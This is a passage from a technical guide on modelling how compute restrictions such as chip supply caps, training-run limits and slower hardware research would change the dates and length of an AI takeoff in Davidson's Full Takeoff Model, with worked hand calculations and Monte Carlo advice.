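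A freeze creates a shortfall in compute that grows slowly, from 0.2 OOMs after five years to 1.2 OOMs after twenty. Its size also depends on the calculation's two simplifications. If new chips improve by 26% a year, the initial rate after wake-up, they make up more of the world's compute and the ten-year shortfall rises to 0.7 OOMs, though the world's compute still grows 25-fold with production frozen. If every chip instead wears out after two years and quality stays constant, freezing production also freezes the stock of chips, and the ten-year shortfall is about 0.9 OOMs (hand calculations).

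To freeze chip production in the simulation, the share of output spent on chips has to fall by 3% a year, which offsets economic growth only while the economy grows at 3%. Two years before full automation, world output is growing at 29% a year in the Monte Carlo medians. With the share still falling at 3%, chip production would then grow at 26% a year (hand calculation). The playground can therefore approximate a freeze for most of a run, but not once automation speeds up the economy.

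### Slower hardware progress

Research spending, r and the physical limit all affect FLOP per dollar. Lower research spending suits a policy that reduces the money or staff available for chip research. A lower r suits a policy that makes research less productive, for example by preventing laboratories from sharing results. The physical limit is a poor way to represent a policy because it describes what nature allows. It also barely affects the results unless it is very low.

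His default of 17% growth in research spending is slightly higher than most of the precedents he found. American civilian research grew 17% a year from 1950 to 1966, and research at ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, grew 17% a year from 2016 to 2021. Space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, but it started small. TSMC's research spending grew only 4% to 5% a year, and growth in most other fields was between 2% and 10%. As with chip production, his lower bound of 8% assumes an effort to grow quickly. The 5% in the table assumes that wake-up does not increase the growth of hardware research.

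Lowering the growth of research spending has little effect at first because cumulative spending lags annual spending. If annual spending grows at 5% instead of 17%, new chips are about 1.5 times worse after five years than they would have been, and about six times worse after ten. Lowering r from 5.2 to 4.3 immediately reduces initial growth in FLOP per dollar from 26% to 21.5%, but new chips are only about two times worse after ten years (hand calculations with r constant over time).

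The ceiling on research spending is even less likely to matter than the ceiling on chip spending. Davidson's 3% ceiling is about $2.5 trillion a year, roughly 35 times what the industry spent when he wrote. Spending would take about 20 years to reach it at 17% growth. Reaching the 1% ceiling in the published summary would take about 15 years (hand calculation). A lower ceiling affects the dates only if spending reaches it within the few years between wake-up and full automation.

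The model also cannot separate research on AI chips from other semiconductor research. It starts from about $80 billion of semiconductor research a year, while Davidson guesses that research on AI chips was a few billion dollars. He thinks AI chip research matters more in the short term, when designers can still adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI, and that broader research matters more later, when progress requires new kinds of computing. A ban on designing better AI chips could therefore slow progress sharply at first while barely changing the model's total research spending.

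### A limit on the size of training runs

The training share is the right parameter to change for a policy that limits training runs but not chip production. In the central case, lowering its ceiling from 10% to 1% leaves the share no room to grow at wake-up. This would prevent a scenario Davidson describes, in which a developer buys most of a year's output from TSMC or NVIDIA and trains a model with 100 times the compute of any earlier run.

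A limit on how fast the training share can grow is harder to choose because Davidson's estimates of that growth vary so much. From 2012 to 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. After subtracting growth in FLOP per dollar and in the number of chips, he estimates that the training share grew about 150% a year. He expects slower growth after wake-up because developers would have to spread training across many more chips, but he could imagine anything from 55%, which adds an OOM every four years, to 450%, which adds 2 OOMs in one year. Growth of 55% could therefore result from difficult engineering alone, without a restriction. Lowering the ceiling on the training share is a clearer test of a restriction, provided the share would otherwise have exceeded the new ceiling.

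Even under a binding ceiling, training runs can keep growing, because a run that uses 1% of world compute grows as world compute does. At the initial rates after wake-up of 22% a year for chips and 26% a year for FLOP per dollar, the permitted run grows tenfold about every five years (hand calculation). To simulate a law that banned training runs above 1e27 FLOP, for example, the ceiling would have to fall every year as world compute rose, but the playground has only a single value for the ceiling.

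Developers might also make up for smaller training runs by letting AI think for longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks this kind of trade-off could shrink the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs. That could fully offset the 1% ceiling, so it is worth simulating a training limit both with and without the trade-off.

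A supply cap works differently because it reduces the compute for both training and running AI, but does not limit the share used for training. A leading developer could still enlarge its training runs by buying or renting chips that others would have used. The leading developers had room to do this at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had computing power equal to fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of the world's AI compute.

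### Counting one policy twice

The simulation passes a change in one input through to everything that depends on it. If there are fewer chips, it automatically reduces the size of the largest training run, the number of AI copies and the number of experiments for software research. A user who enters a supply cap should therefore not also lower the training share or the growth of software research to represent these effects.

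Some policies have two separate effects, so changing two inputs is correct, but each change needs its own justification. For example, a ban on exporting chipmaking equipment could slow the construction of factories and also prevent them from making more advanced chips. Slower growth in chip production represents the slower construction. A longer delay between designing a chip and manufacturing it may represent the loss of quality more accurately than lower research spending, because researchers could still design better chips.

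### Growth before and after wake-up

The model has separate growth rates for the periods before and after wake-up, so entering a restriction that covers both periods requires changing both rates. The earlier period can matter more because it lasts longer. The simulation starts in 2022, so on the Monte Carlo median dates the earlier period lasts about 15 years and the later one about 7. By hand calculation, reducing the growth of chip production by 10 percentage points lowers annual production by about 0.6 OOMs over the earlier period and 0.3 OOMs over the later one. Changing only the later rate would therefore miss about two thirds of the effect.

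Lower growth before wake-up also delays wake-up, so the faster growth rates start later for every kind of investment. A restriction that begins at wake-up cannot cause this delay.

Slower growth before wake-up generally leaves less compute afterwards, but the training share is an exception because developers who scale it up more slowly before wake-up have more room to do so later. Reducing only the earlier growth rate may therefore simulate a delay that developers quickly make up. Simulating a permanent limit on training runs also requires a lower ceiling.

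### What the playground cannot represent

Growth rates change only at wake-up, so a user cannot make a cap start or end in a chosen year without changing the code. A user can approximate a cap that starts before wake-up by using an average growth rate. Suppose chip production grows 20% a year from 2022 to 2027, and a cap then holds growth to 6% a year until wake-up in 2037. The average is 10.7%, so the growth of the spending share before wake-up should be set to 7.7%. This gives the right annual production in 2037 but a stock of chips about 18% too small, because the average understates production in the early years (hand calculation). If the restriction moves wake-up to a different year, the user has to recalculate the average and run the model again.

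A temporary cap is harder to approximate because factories might expand unusually fast after it ends to meet built-up demand, and the average growth rate would have to include that rebound. A proper simulation would need code that makes growth depend on the calendar year.

The model also does not represent individual countries. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a single world economy with one supply each of capital, labour and effective compute. To simulate a cap on one country, a user first has to estimate its effect on the world. Suppose a country that buys 30% of the world's chips stops buying them. If buyers elsewhere take those chips, world production does not change. If nobody else buys them, annual production falls once by 30%, or about 0.15 OOMs (hand calculation), without permanently slowing its growth. If the restricted country also had the largest training run,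 the training share might fall too, depending on how close its foreign competitors were.

Finally, a user cannot cap AI chips alone, because the model does not separate them from other computing. This matters because compute for AI can grow much faster than compute in general. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI-relevant compute will grow 2.25-fold a year through December 2027, while the leading company's share of it grows 1.5-fold. In the FTM, the initial rates for chips and FLOP per dollar after wake-up imply growth of about 1.6-fold a year (hand calculation).

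The model can represent a switch in factory production from ordinary chips to AI chips only as growth in the training share. Davidson lists the difficulty of this switch as one reason his estimate of that growth is uncertain. The closest way to enter a cap on AI chips is therefore to slow the growth of the training share. But this leaves the compute for running AI unchanged, whereas an actual cap would reduce it.

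## Calculating how many years full automation is delayed

The delay is the difference between two dates: the year of full automation in a run with the restriction, and the year in an otherwise identical run without it. Full automation comes one transition length after the 20% milestone, so the delay always has two parts:

delay to full automation = delay to the 20% milestone + change in transition length

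Suppose the baseline run reaches the 20% milestone in 2039 and full automation in 2044, as in Davidson's best-guess case, and a hypothetical restricted run reaches them in 2041.5 and 2047.5. Full automation is delayed by 3.5 years, of which 2.5 come from reaching the milestone later and 1 comes from the transition between the two taking 6 years instead of 5. If a restriction shortened the transition, it would delay the milestone by more than it delayed full automation.

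A user can check the first part by comparing the wake-up dates in the two runs. If the restriction changes only the growth rates after wake-up, the dates should be identical, and any difference means that someone changed another input by mistake. The Monte Carlo medians for wake-up and the 20% milestone are only 1.7 years apart, so a restriction that starts at wake-up has little time to delay the milestone, and most of the delay to full automation has to come from a longer transition.

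### Choosing the baseline

The baseline and restricted runs should start from the same preset and differ only in the inputs that represent the restriction. Users need to run the baseline themselves, because published dates come from different versions and settings. Playground users have reported that the best-guess preset reaches full automation in 2040, while Davidson's summary gives 2044, probably because the preset lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer.

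A mismatch of this size can make a delay look like a speedup. If a user starts from a preset that gives 2040, enters a restriction and gets 2043, the delay is 3 years. Comparing 2043 with the published 2044 would suggest that the restriction brought full automation forward by a year.

### Published results that bear on the delay

There appears to be no published run of the model with a compute restriction. The first place to look for dates at low, central and high rates of chip growth is the full sensitivity analysis in section 7 of Davidson's report, in *Part 2*, since neither his summary nor the published reviews give any. A few other results give a rough idea of how long the delays might be.

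The closest available estimate for a spending limit comes from comparing the FTM with Bio Anchors. In Bio Anchors, spending on the largest training run grows only 3% a year once it reaches about $200 billion. In the FTM, it keeps doubling about every three years, up to roughly 1% of world GDP. Davidson estimates that this faster growth brings AGI forward by about 2 years, so a policy that held spending to the Bio Anchors path might delay AGI by about 2 years. The estimate is approximate because it compares two models instead of changing one input in the same model.

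His summary gives dates at low, central and high settings for only one input, the AGI training requirement, and the effective FLOP gap changes with it.

| AGI training requirement (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap (OOMs) | Full automation in the FTM | Transformative AI in Bio Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 1e36 | 4 | 2044 | 2050 |
| 1e39 | 6 | 2050 | 2062 |

By hand calculation, each extra OOM in the requirement delays full automation in the FTM by 2 years. The two Monte Carlo analyses, with median requirements of 1e36 and 1e31, give 1.9 years per OOM.

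These results can also be used to estimate the effect of a limit on training runs. In the model, the tasks that AI can perform depend on how close the largest run comes to the requirement. Making every training run ten times smaller therefore has nearly the same effect as requiring ten times more training compute for every level of ability. A user can simulate this limit by raising the requirement from 1e36 to 1e37 and leaving the gap at 4 OOMs.

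By this reasoning, a tenfold reduction in every training run would delay full automation by at least about 2 years. The true figure is probably higher, because the gap in the table widens as the requirement rises, and this offsets part of the delay. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that, with the requirement fixed, a wider gap brings full automation forward because weaker AI systems start to speed up research earlier.

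This shortcut works only if the policy shrinks every training run by the same factor. It does not apply to a ceiling that the training share reaches years later, or to a cap on chip supply, which would leave less compute for running AI and for software experiments.

#### The parameter rankings

Davidson lists the seven inputs that matter most for transition length, and none of them measures the supply of compute. After the AGI training requirement and the gap, the list continues with:

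- how much researchers duplicate one another's work;
- the returns to software research;
- how much easier AI research is to automate than other work;
- how far the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold up research;
- how far longer thinking can replace a larger training run.

This list is not evidence that chip supply hardly affects the date, because Epoch AI's code ranks inputs by how much the transition length changes between each input's conservative and aggressive values. Epoch AI calls the analysis "superficial". An input that delayed both milestones by four years would leave the transition length unchanged and rank last.

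#### Runs by reviewers

Reviewers and forum commenters who tried the playground do not appear to have published any runs with less compute. Kokotajlo's run changed the AGI training requirement, the gap and the returns to software research. Astral Codex Ten found that a higher requirement made the date later and a lower one made it earlier, and that most other changes moved the date slightly without removing the sharp acceleration near the end.

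One way to remove the acceleration was to set the "R&D parallelization penalty" very low, which makes researchers duplicate more of one another's work. Astral Codex Ten thought the values needed did not match what economists observe. These trials suggest that a moderate compute restriction would shift the date without preventing the acceleration, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### One-off cuts

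The simplest restriction to calculate by hand is a single permanent cut in effective compute, after which growth continues at its old pace:

delay = size of the cut ÷ growth of effective compute

The delay in years is the cut in orders of magnitude (OOMs) divided by the yearly growth of effective compute in OOMs. A tenfold cut is 1 OOM, so it delays full automation by 2.5 years if effective compute grows by 0.4 OOMs a year, its pace after wake-up once the training share reaches its ceiling. During the best-guess transition, effective compute grows by 4 OOMs in 5 years, an average of 0.8 OOMs a year. At that pace, the same cut delays full automation by 1.25 years. Both delays are hand calculations.

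The pace changes a great deal as full automation approaches. The figures in the table are hand calculations based on the median doubling times from Davidson's Monte Carlo simulations, converted into OOMs a year, plus 19% annual growth in the share of world output spent on chips. They exclude growth in the training share and assume that every chip is new.

| Time before full automation | Growth of effective compute (OOMs a year) | Time to make up a tenfold cut |
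|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.30 | 3.4 years |
| 5 years | 0.36 | 2.8 years |
| 2 years | 0.71 | 1.4 years |
| 1 year | 3.0 | 4 months |

The growth rate to use when converting a compute cut into years of delay depends on why growth speeds up. Suppose effective compute grows 0.4 OOMs a year until AI reaches the 20% milestone and 0.8 OOMs a year afterwards, because AI is then doing part of the research. A tenfold cut before the milestone adds 1 OOM to the growth needed at the slower rate, so it delays the milestone, and therefore full automation, by 2.5 years. A tenfold cut halfway through the transition lengthens the transition by 1.25 years.

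If growth speeds up because human investment rises on a fixed schedule, the faster pace arrives on time even if AI is behind. The world then makes up an early cut at 0.8 OOMs a year, so the cut delays full automation by 1.25 years instead of 2.5. The simulation contains both kinds of growth, so the delay from an early cut should fall between these two figures.

#### A temporary halt

Stopping chip production for a certain time would delay full automation by less than that, because algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. Suppose a war closed the leading chip factories, and competitors needed 20 months to restore production to its old level. If hardware research stopped too, chips and FLOP per dollar would both end up 20 months behind, but full automation would be delayed by less than 20 months.

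The delay is therefore the length of the halt multiplied by the fraction of growth that comes from hardware. At growth rates of 22% for chips, 40% for FLOP per dollar and 31% for software, that fraction is (22 + 40) ÷ (22 + 40 + 31), or two thirds. A 20-month halt would delay full automation by about 13 months (hand calculation). The delay would be shorter if chip designers kept working during the halt, or if the training share had not yet reached its ceiling.

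In the simulation, a halt would also leave less compute for software experiments, which would make the delay somewhat longer.

### Restrictions that slow growth

Most of the restrictions that a user can enter reduce a growth rate, so the shortfall in compute starts at zero and builds up. On the date when the baseline reaches full automation, the restricted world is still short of the AGI training requirement, and it has to cover the remaining distance at its own slower pace:

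delay = shortfall on the baseline date ÷ growth of effective compute under the restriction

The delay therefore depends on how long the restriction has been in force by the baseline date. If a policy reduces growth from 0.4 to 0.3 OOMs a year, an increase that would have taken 5 years takes 6.7, a delay of 1.7 years, and one that would have taken 15 years takes 20, a delay of 5 years (hand calculations).

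This effect is stronger when hardware research slows. Without AI automation, holding growth in research spending at 5% a year leaves FLOP per dollar about 0.2 OOMs lower after five years and 0.8 lower after ten, so the shortfall roughly quadruples when the time doubles.

With hardware research at 5%, growth in chips, FLOP per dollar and software adds up to 79% a year, or 0.34 OOMs. Dividing the two shortfalls by this rate gives delays of about half a year and 2.2 years (hand calculations). These figures are slightly too high because the calculation assumes every chip in use is new.

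### How the delay depends on the AGI training requirement

Slower growth delays full automation less when the AGI training requirement is low, because its effect has fewer years to add up. The next table uses hand calculations to compare three of the restrictions from the previous section at three training requirements. The calculations start when the largest training run uses 1e31 effective FLOP and the training share can still grow by 1 OOM. The baseline uses the default growth rates after wake-up, including the gradual speed-up in hardware research. The calculations assume that the stock of chips starts at two years' production, no chips wear out, and AI does none of the research.

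| | Requirement of 7e33 | Requirement of 1e36 | Requirement of 4e38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to reach the requirement without a restriction | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Delay if the training share cannot rise above 1% | 2.4 years | 2.0 years | 1.8 years |
| Delay if hardware research spending grows 5% a year instead of 17% | 0.3 years | 1.6 years | 4.1 years |
| Delay if chip production grows 6% a year instead of 22% | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |

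The limit on the training share removes 1 OOM of compute within about three years and nothing afterwards, so it works like a one-off cut. The delay it causes is slightly shorter if full automation requires more compute, because hardware progress has had more time to speed up and the world makes up the missing OOM faster. The other two restrictions add to the shortfall every year.

The ranking of the restrictions therefore depends on the assumed requirement. At the lowest requirement, the limit on training runs causes by far the longest delay, and slower hardware research has little effect. At the highest, slower hardware research causes more than twice as much delay as the limit on training runs.

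In the middle column, the three restrictions delay full automation by between 1.4 and 2.0 years, in line with the 2 years that Davidson's results imply for a spending limit or for tenfold smaller training runs. This agreement is only a rough check, because the hand calculations leave out AI automation, which would affect the delays in two opposing ways. AI that does much of the research would make up a shortfall faster, shortening the delay, but smaller training runs would also postpone the automation itself, lengthening the delay. Only a simulation can show which effect is larger for a particular restriction.

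#### Results from user runs

A few runs by playground users fit this pattern, although none restricts compute. Lowering the parallelisation penalty from 0.7 to 0.1 slows all research. With the best-guess preset, this change delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045. With the aggressive preset, it delayed full automation by only about 2 years, from 2027.

Another user raised the annual growth in the share of world output spent on chips after wake-up from 19% to 40%. Takeoff came about four months sooner. That run used an AGI training requirement of 2e32 and faster growth rates based on newer data, so full automation was only a few years away. A restriction that cut this growth by a similar amount might have delayed takeoff by only a few months, because it would have had little time to take effect.

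#### When the restriction starts

The requirement matters most if a policy starts on a fixed date. If a restriction begins in 2030, the shortfall has 8, 14 or 20 years to grow before Davidson's dates of 2038, 2044 and 2050.

The delay from a restriction that begins at wake-up, when AI can automate 6% of tasks, depends more on the gap than on the requirement. If the requirement rises by 3 OOMs and the gap stays the same, wake-up also moves 3 OOMs higher. The distance from wake-up to full automation doesn't change, so the restriction is in force for little extra time. In Davidson's three scenarios the gap widens as the requirement rises, so both kinds of restriction would be in force for longer in the later scenarios.

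### Running a range of requirements

Each pair of runs gives the delay for only one training requirement, and nobody knows the requirement for AGI to within several orders of magnitude. It is more useful to report the delay at several requirements, such as 1e31, 1e33, 1e36 and 1e39 FLOP. If the delay is 3 months at one end and 4 years at the other, readers can use the figure that fits their own view of how hard AGI is to train.

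A low requirement calls for a narrower gap. With a requirement of 1e31 effective FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, AI could automate 20% of tasks at 1e27, and Davidson doubts that this is enough. He uses a gap of 3 OOMs with a requirement of 1e33. The gap must be the same in both runs of a pair, and the user should report it along with the requirement.

In the published Monte Carlo results, the requirement affects late dates for full automation much more than early ones. When the median requirement falls from 1e36 to 1e31, the 20th percentile moves about 4 years earlier, from 2032.7 to 2028.6, while the 80th moves about 26 years earlier, from 2070.3 to 2044.1 (differences calculated by hand).

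The delay also depends on other inputs, such as the returns to research and the room to scale. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer asks for each input's average effect across all possible values of the other inputs, and for the joint effects of pairs of inputs. A Monte Carlo analysis can give the average effect of a restriction if it compares each simulation with a restricted version of the same simulation.

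#### Using the same draws in both runs

The user draws a full set of inputs, runs the model, then applies the restriction to the same inputs and runs it again. The difference between the two dates of full automation is the delay for that draw. Repeating this for thousands of draws gives a distribution of delays. For a cap on growth, the restricted run should use either the cap or the drawn value, whichever is lower. Otherwise the cap would speed up growth in draws where the drawn value is already below it.

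If the two sets of simulations use different draws, chance differences in the AGI training requirement and other inputs can hide the delay. The published dates of full automation span about 38 years between the 20th and 80th percentiles, so the difference between the medians of two independent sets of 100 simulations has a standard error of about 4 years. That is longer than most of the delays in the table above. Even with 10,000 simulations in each set, the standard error is about 0.4 years (both standard errors are hand calculations). Epoch AI's instructions for running the Monte Carlo analysis do not describe a way to reuse draws, so a user may have to add this feature to the code.

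A second problem is that subtracting medians can give the wrong answer however many simulations are run. Suppose three draws reach full automation in 2035, 2040 and 2045, and a restriction moves them to 2043, 2041 and 2046. The delays are 8 years, 1 year and 1 year, so the median delay is 1 year. But the median date moves from 2040 to 2043, so subtracting the medians gives 3 years. The identity at the start of this section holds for each pair of runs and for averages over the same pairs, but it can fail for medians.

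#### Why the existing simulations are not enough

New runs are needed because comparing the published simulations with slow chip growth to those with fast chip growth would exaggerate the effect of chips. Davidson correlated the inputs, so simulations with slow chip growth also tend to have higher AGI training requirements and slow growth in hardware and software research. He thinks he probably made the correlations too strong.

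The published simulations also may not include growth as slow as a restriction would cause. Davidson drew every input from within its conservative-to-aggressive range, and chip growth of 6% a year is probably below that range. Epoch AI's instructions instead describe the conservative and aggressive values as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, which would allow a few draws outside the range, but too few to measure a delay.

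#### Simulations that run past 2100

In the published Monte Carlo analysis, 11% of simulations do not reach full automation before 2100. A restriction would push more simulations past that date. These additional simulations are slow scenarios, in which a restriction has the longest time to act, so they probably include some of the longest delays. Leaving them out would underestimate the average delay.

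The median delay is safer than the mean because it can be calculated without knowing the exact length of every delay. If a simulation reaches full automation in 2090 without the restriction but has not reached it by 2100 with the restriction, the delay is more than 10 years. If the median is only 2 or 3 years, that delay is above it, whatever its exact length. If neither run reaches full automation by 2100, the delay is unknown, so the user should report the number of such pairs separately.

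## Whether a restriction lengthens or shortens the transition

A compute restriction can make the transition longer or shorter, depending on whether it is still in force when AI reaches the 20% milestone. If it lasts through the transition, effective compute grows more slowly and the world takes longer to cross the effective FLOP gap. If it limits the size of the largest training run before the milestone and then lapses, developers begin the transition with more room to scale. They can then cross part of the gap using existing chips, which is much faster than waiting for new ones.

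### Restrictions that last through the transition

The hand-calculation formula gives a transition of 7.4 years without a restriction or AI automation. In that baseline, the rising training share covers 1 OOM of the 4-OOM gap, and growth in chips, FLOP per dollar and software covers the other 3. The table shows the effect of changing one part of this hand calculation at a time.

| Restriction during the transition | Combined growth of chips, FLOP per dollar and software | Transition length (years) |
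|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 7.4 |
| Chip production grows 10% a year instead of 22% | 81% | 8.5 |
| FLOP per dollar grows 26% a year instead of 40% | 79% | 8.7 |
| Chip production does not grow | 71% | 9.7 |
| Training share cannot rise | 93% | 9.9 |
| FLOP per dollar does not improve | 53% | 13.0 |

Slower hardware progress has the largest potential effect because FLOP per dollar contributes 40 of the 93 percentage points of growth. The 13.0-year transition is an extreme case because it requires hardware research to stop producing any improvement. If hardware research spending failed to speed up at wake-up, FLOP per dollar would keep growing at 26% and the transition would take 8.7 years.

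Freezing the training share leaves growth at 93% a year, but that growth has to cover all 4 orders of magnitude of the gap instead of 3.

The formula overstates the effect of slower chip production because it ignores the stock of older chips. If the stock starts at two years' production, cutting chip growth to 10% lengthens the transition by about 0.8 years instead of the formula's 1.1 (hand calculation). If production would otherwise have grown 40% a year, the baseline transition would be 6.2 years instead of 7.4.

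The closest published calculation for a spending limit is in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which applies the growth rates from Bio Anchors to a gap of four orders of magnitude. Davidson calculates that crossing the gap would take 11 years while spending on the largest run grows 28% a year, and 15 years once that growth has slowed to 3%. In that framework, which has no AI automation, a limit that slowed growth to 3% before the transition began would lengthen the transition by about 4 years.

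### Restrictions that lapse

Suppose a government keeps the largest training run ten times smaller than it would otherwise be, and lifts the limit when AI reaches the 20% milestone. At 0.4 OOMs a year, making up the missing OOM delays the milestone by 2.5 years. But the training share can then grow by 2 OOMs instead of 1. While the share rises at 72% a year, effective compute grows at 0.72 OOMs a year and crosses the gap to full automation in 5.6 years. The transition is almost 2 years shorter than in the baseline, so full automation comes just over half a year late (hand calculation).

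The next table compares this policy with others that affect the training share. Year 0 is the date AI reaches the 20% milestone in the baseline, and all figures were calculated by hand.

| Policy | 20% milestone | Transition length | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Share cannot rise after the milestone | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Largest run ten times smaller throughout | 2.5 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
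| Largest run ten times smaller until the milestone, then no limit | 2.5 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Developers use all their room before the milestone | −2.5 | 9.9 | 7.4 |

Freezing the share at the milestone delays full automation by 2.5 years, and so does making every training run ten times smaller. The freeze lengthens the transition by 2.5 years, while the uniform cut delays its start by that much and leaves its length unchanged. The length of the transition therefore can't be inferred from the delay to full automation, and anyone reporting the model's results should give both.

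The result for a limit that lapses depends heavily on how fast the training share can rise afterwards. At 72% a year, the share has risen by only 1.7 of its 2 orders of magnitude by full automation, and the shortfall causes the half-year delay. At 110% a year, the other rate in Davidson's report, the share catches up completely, so the transition takes 5.0 years and full automation is not delayed. At 55%, the bottom of his range, the transition takes 6.2 years and the delay is 1.3 years (hand calculations).

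With a gap of 4 OOMs, even an instant jump of 2 OOMs in the training share leaves 2 OOMs to cross by slower means. The same jump would cover the whole of a 2-OOM gap. The transition across a 2-OOM gap takes 5.0 years if the share has no room to rise, but about 10 months if the share has 2 OOMs of room and rises at 450% a year, the fastest rate Davidson could imagine (hand calculations). He singles out this combination of a narrow gap, plenty of room and a quick scale-up as a route to an extremely fast takeoff.

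Lifting a cap on chip supply would not produce the same rebound, because factories would first have to make the missing chips. A supply cap could even reduce the room to scale. If the cap halved the world's compute and leading developers outbid everyone else to keep their training runs the same size, those runs would use twice the share of the world's compute. The room to scale at the milestone would fall from 1 OOM to 0.7, and the transition would take 8.2 years even if the cap ended at the milestone and chip production then grew at its normal rate (hand calculation). The simulation does not show this effect because its training share follows a preset growth rate regardless of chip supply.

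#### Entering a lapse in the playground

To approximate a limit that lapses, a user can lower only the training share's growth before wake-up. The limit then lapses at wake-up instead of at the 20% milestone.

This earlier lapse gives the share more time to recover, but the restriction also delays wake-up and the faster investment that follows. If effective compute grows by 0.3 OOMs a year before wake-up, making the largest run ten times smaller delays wake-up by 3.3 years. The extra OOM of room then shortens the path to full automation by 2.5 years, so the net delay is just under a year. The transition shortens from 8.7 years to 6.2, allowing for the half OOM that the share gains between wake-up and the milestone (hand calculations).

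### The case for scaling up early, and the case against

Davidson makes the same argument in reverse in the *Takeoff speeds report*. He writes that one sure way to prevent a sudden jump is to scale up training runs before AI becomes very capable, which he calls a "counter-intuitive implication". Developers would then have no room left to scale when AI reached the 20% milestone. In the last row of the table above, for example, the milestone comes 2.5 years earlier and the transition lasts 9.9 years instead of 7.4.

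Davidson does not conclude that developers should scale up, because larger training runs might trigger wake-up and bring AGI forward by many years, leaving less time for safety research and other preparations. The hand calculation leaves out this effect. It assumes that investment follows a fixed schedule and that AI does none of the research, so full automation arrives on the same date whether or not developers scale up early. In the simulation, a larger training run brings forward both wake-up and the point at which AI starts to speed up research, so full automation should come sooner.

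The same omission understates the effect of a restriction that later lapses. Smaller training runs postpone AI's contribution to research, so in a simulation the delay to full automation should be longer than half a year.

A limit that lapses therefore delays the start of the transition but shortens the transition itself. In the hand calculation, the world gains 2.5 years before the 20% milestone and loses 1.9 years after it. Davidson gives several reasons why years after the milestone could be worth more than years before it. Researchers could study systems that resemble dangerous AI but are not yet dangerous, and people would have longer to respond to clear evidence of risk. A longer transition also gives AI progress more time to spread around the world, so one developer or country is less likely to gain a decisive lead.

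Those benefits depend on people using the time. The model can estimate how many years a policy moves from one period to the other, but not how valuable a year in either period is.

Even without a policy restricting compute, developers may use up some of the room to scale. Davidson lists this in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* as one reason progress might be slower after the 20% milestone than it is today.

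### How much of the speed comes from AI itself

The calculations so far leave out AI automation, which accounts for most of the speed of the transition in the full simulation. To measure its effect, Davidson and Epoch AI reran five scenarios with automation turned off. The scenario names combine short, medium or long timelines with best-guess, aggressive or conservative inputs. The table gives transition lengths in years for tasks across the economy and for tasks in hardware and software research. The speed-up was calculated by hand.

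| Scenario | Economy, with automation | Economy, without | Speed-up | Research, with automation | Research, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Long, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 | 18.0 | 56.8 |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 | 32.3 | 49.4 |

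Davidson's overall figure of about 2.5 is close to the average speed-up across all ten pairs, 2.6 (hand calculation). In the medium best-guess scenario, automation shortens the transition by 9 years, which is more than any restriction in the first table adds. But a restriction also weakens the feedback, because a smaller training run can automate fewer tasks.

In the medium aggressive scenario, the transition takes less than a year even without automation, so a very fast transition does not require feedback. Davidson attributes transitions of under a year mostly to a narrow gap combined with plenty of room to scale, and to AI having already automated much of AI research by the time the transition starts. A limit on the training share directly affects the first cause.

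#### An anomaly in the short scenario

Without automation, the transition is longer in the short scenario than in the medium one, at 16.5 years compared with 14.0. For research tasks, it is shorter in the short scenario, at 8.8 years compared with 12.5. The most likely explanation is a shortage of compute for running AI. When AGI is easy to train, AI may be able to perform a task before the world has enough chips to replace everyone who does it. Research employs far fewer people than the whole economy, so replacing them takes far fewer copies of the AI.

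If this explanation is right, the type of restriction matters more when AGI is easy to train. A cap on chip supply would also reduce the compute available for running copies of the AI, so it might lengthen the transition more than a limit on the share of compute used for training.

#### A rough calculation with feedback

Feedback from automation changes the effect of a restriction. Suppose the fraction of tasks that AI has automated, f, rises evenly from 20% to 100% as effective compute crosses the gap, and that automation multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1−f), the smallest boost that the model's production functions allow. The time needed for each part of the gap is then proportional to 1−f, which averages 0.4, so the transition is 2.5 times as fast as it would be without automation.

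Under these assumptions, a restriction lengthens the transition by the same percentage with or without feedback, but adds fewer years with feedback. Cutting chip growth to 10% lengthens the transition by 15%, from 7.4 years to 8.5 without feedback and from 3.0 to 3.4 with it. An extra 15% on the best-guess transition of 5 years would be about nine months (hand calculations).

The timing of a restriction also matters more. In this calculation, the first half of the gap takes up three quarters of the transition, so a restriction that begins when AI has automated 60% of tasks can affect only the last quarter. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the same pattern, in which early AI systems shorten the early stages only slightly, while later systems do most of the research and greatly shorten the late stages.

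The calculation is too simple to replace a simulation. It applies the same boost to chip production as to research, although the boost to chip production is smaller in the model. It also spreads automation evenly over the gap, while in the model more of it happens near the end. Both simplifications exaggerate the speed-up. However, the calculation counts only the smallest possible boost, which understates the speed-up because large numbers of AI copies would accelerate research further.

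Feedback also leaves less time for the training share to grow into any extra room. At 72% a year, the share rises by 1.6 OOMs in five years but only 0.9 in three. A second OOM of room would therefore go unused in a three-year transition, and a restriction that lapsed would do little to shorten the transition unless developers could scale up faster than the default rate.

#### How far AI research is ahead of the economy

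How strong the feedback is at the start of the transition depends on how much of AI research AI has already automated. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's cautious guess is that AI will have automated 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research when it reaches 20% of the economy, making research about 1.3 times as fast. His somewhat aggressive guess is 40%, making research about 1.8 times as fast. He gives a 15% chance that the effect is smaller than this range and a 30% chance that it is larger.

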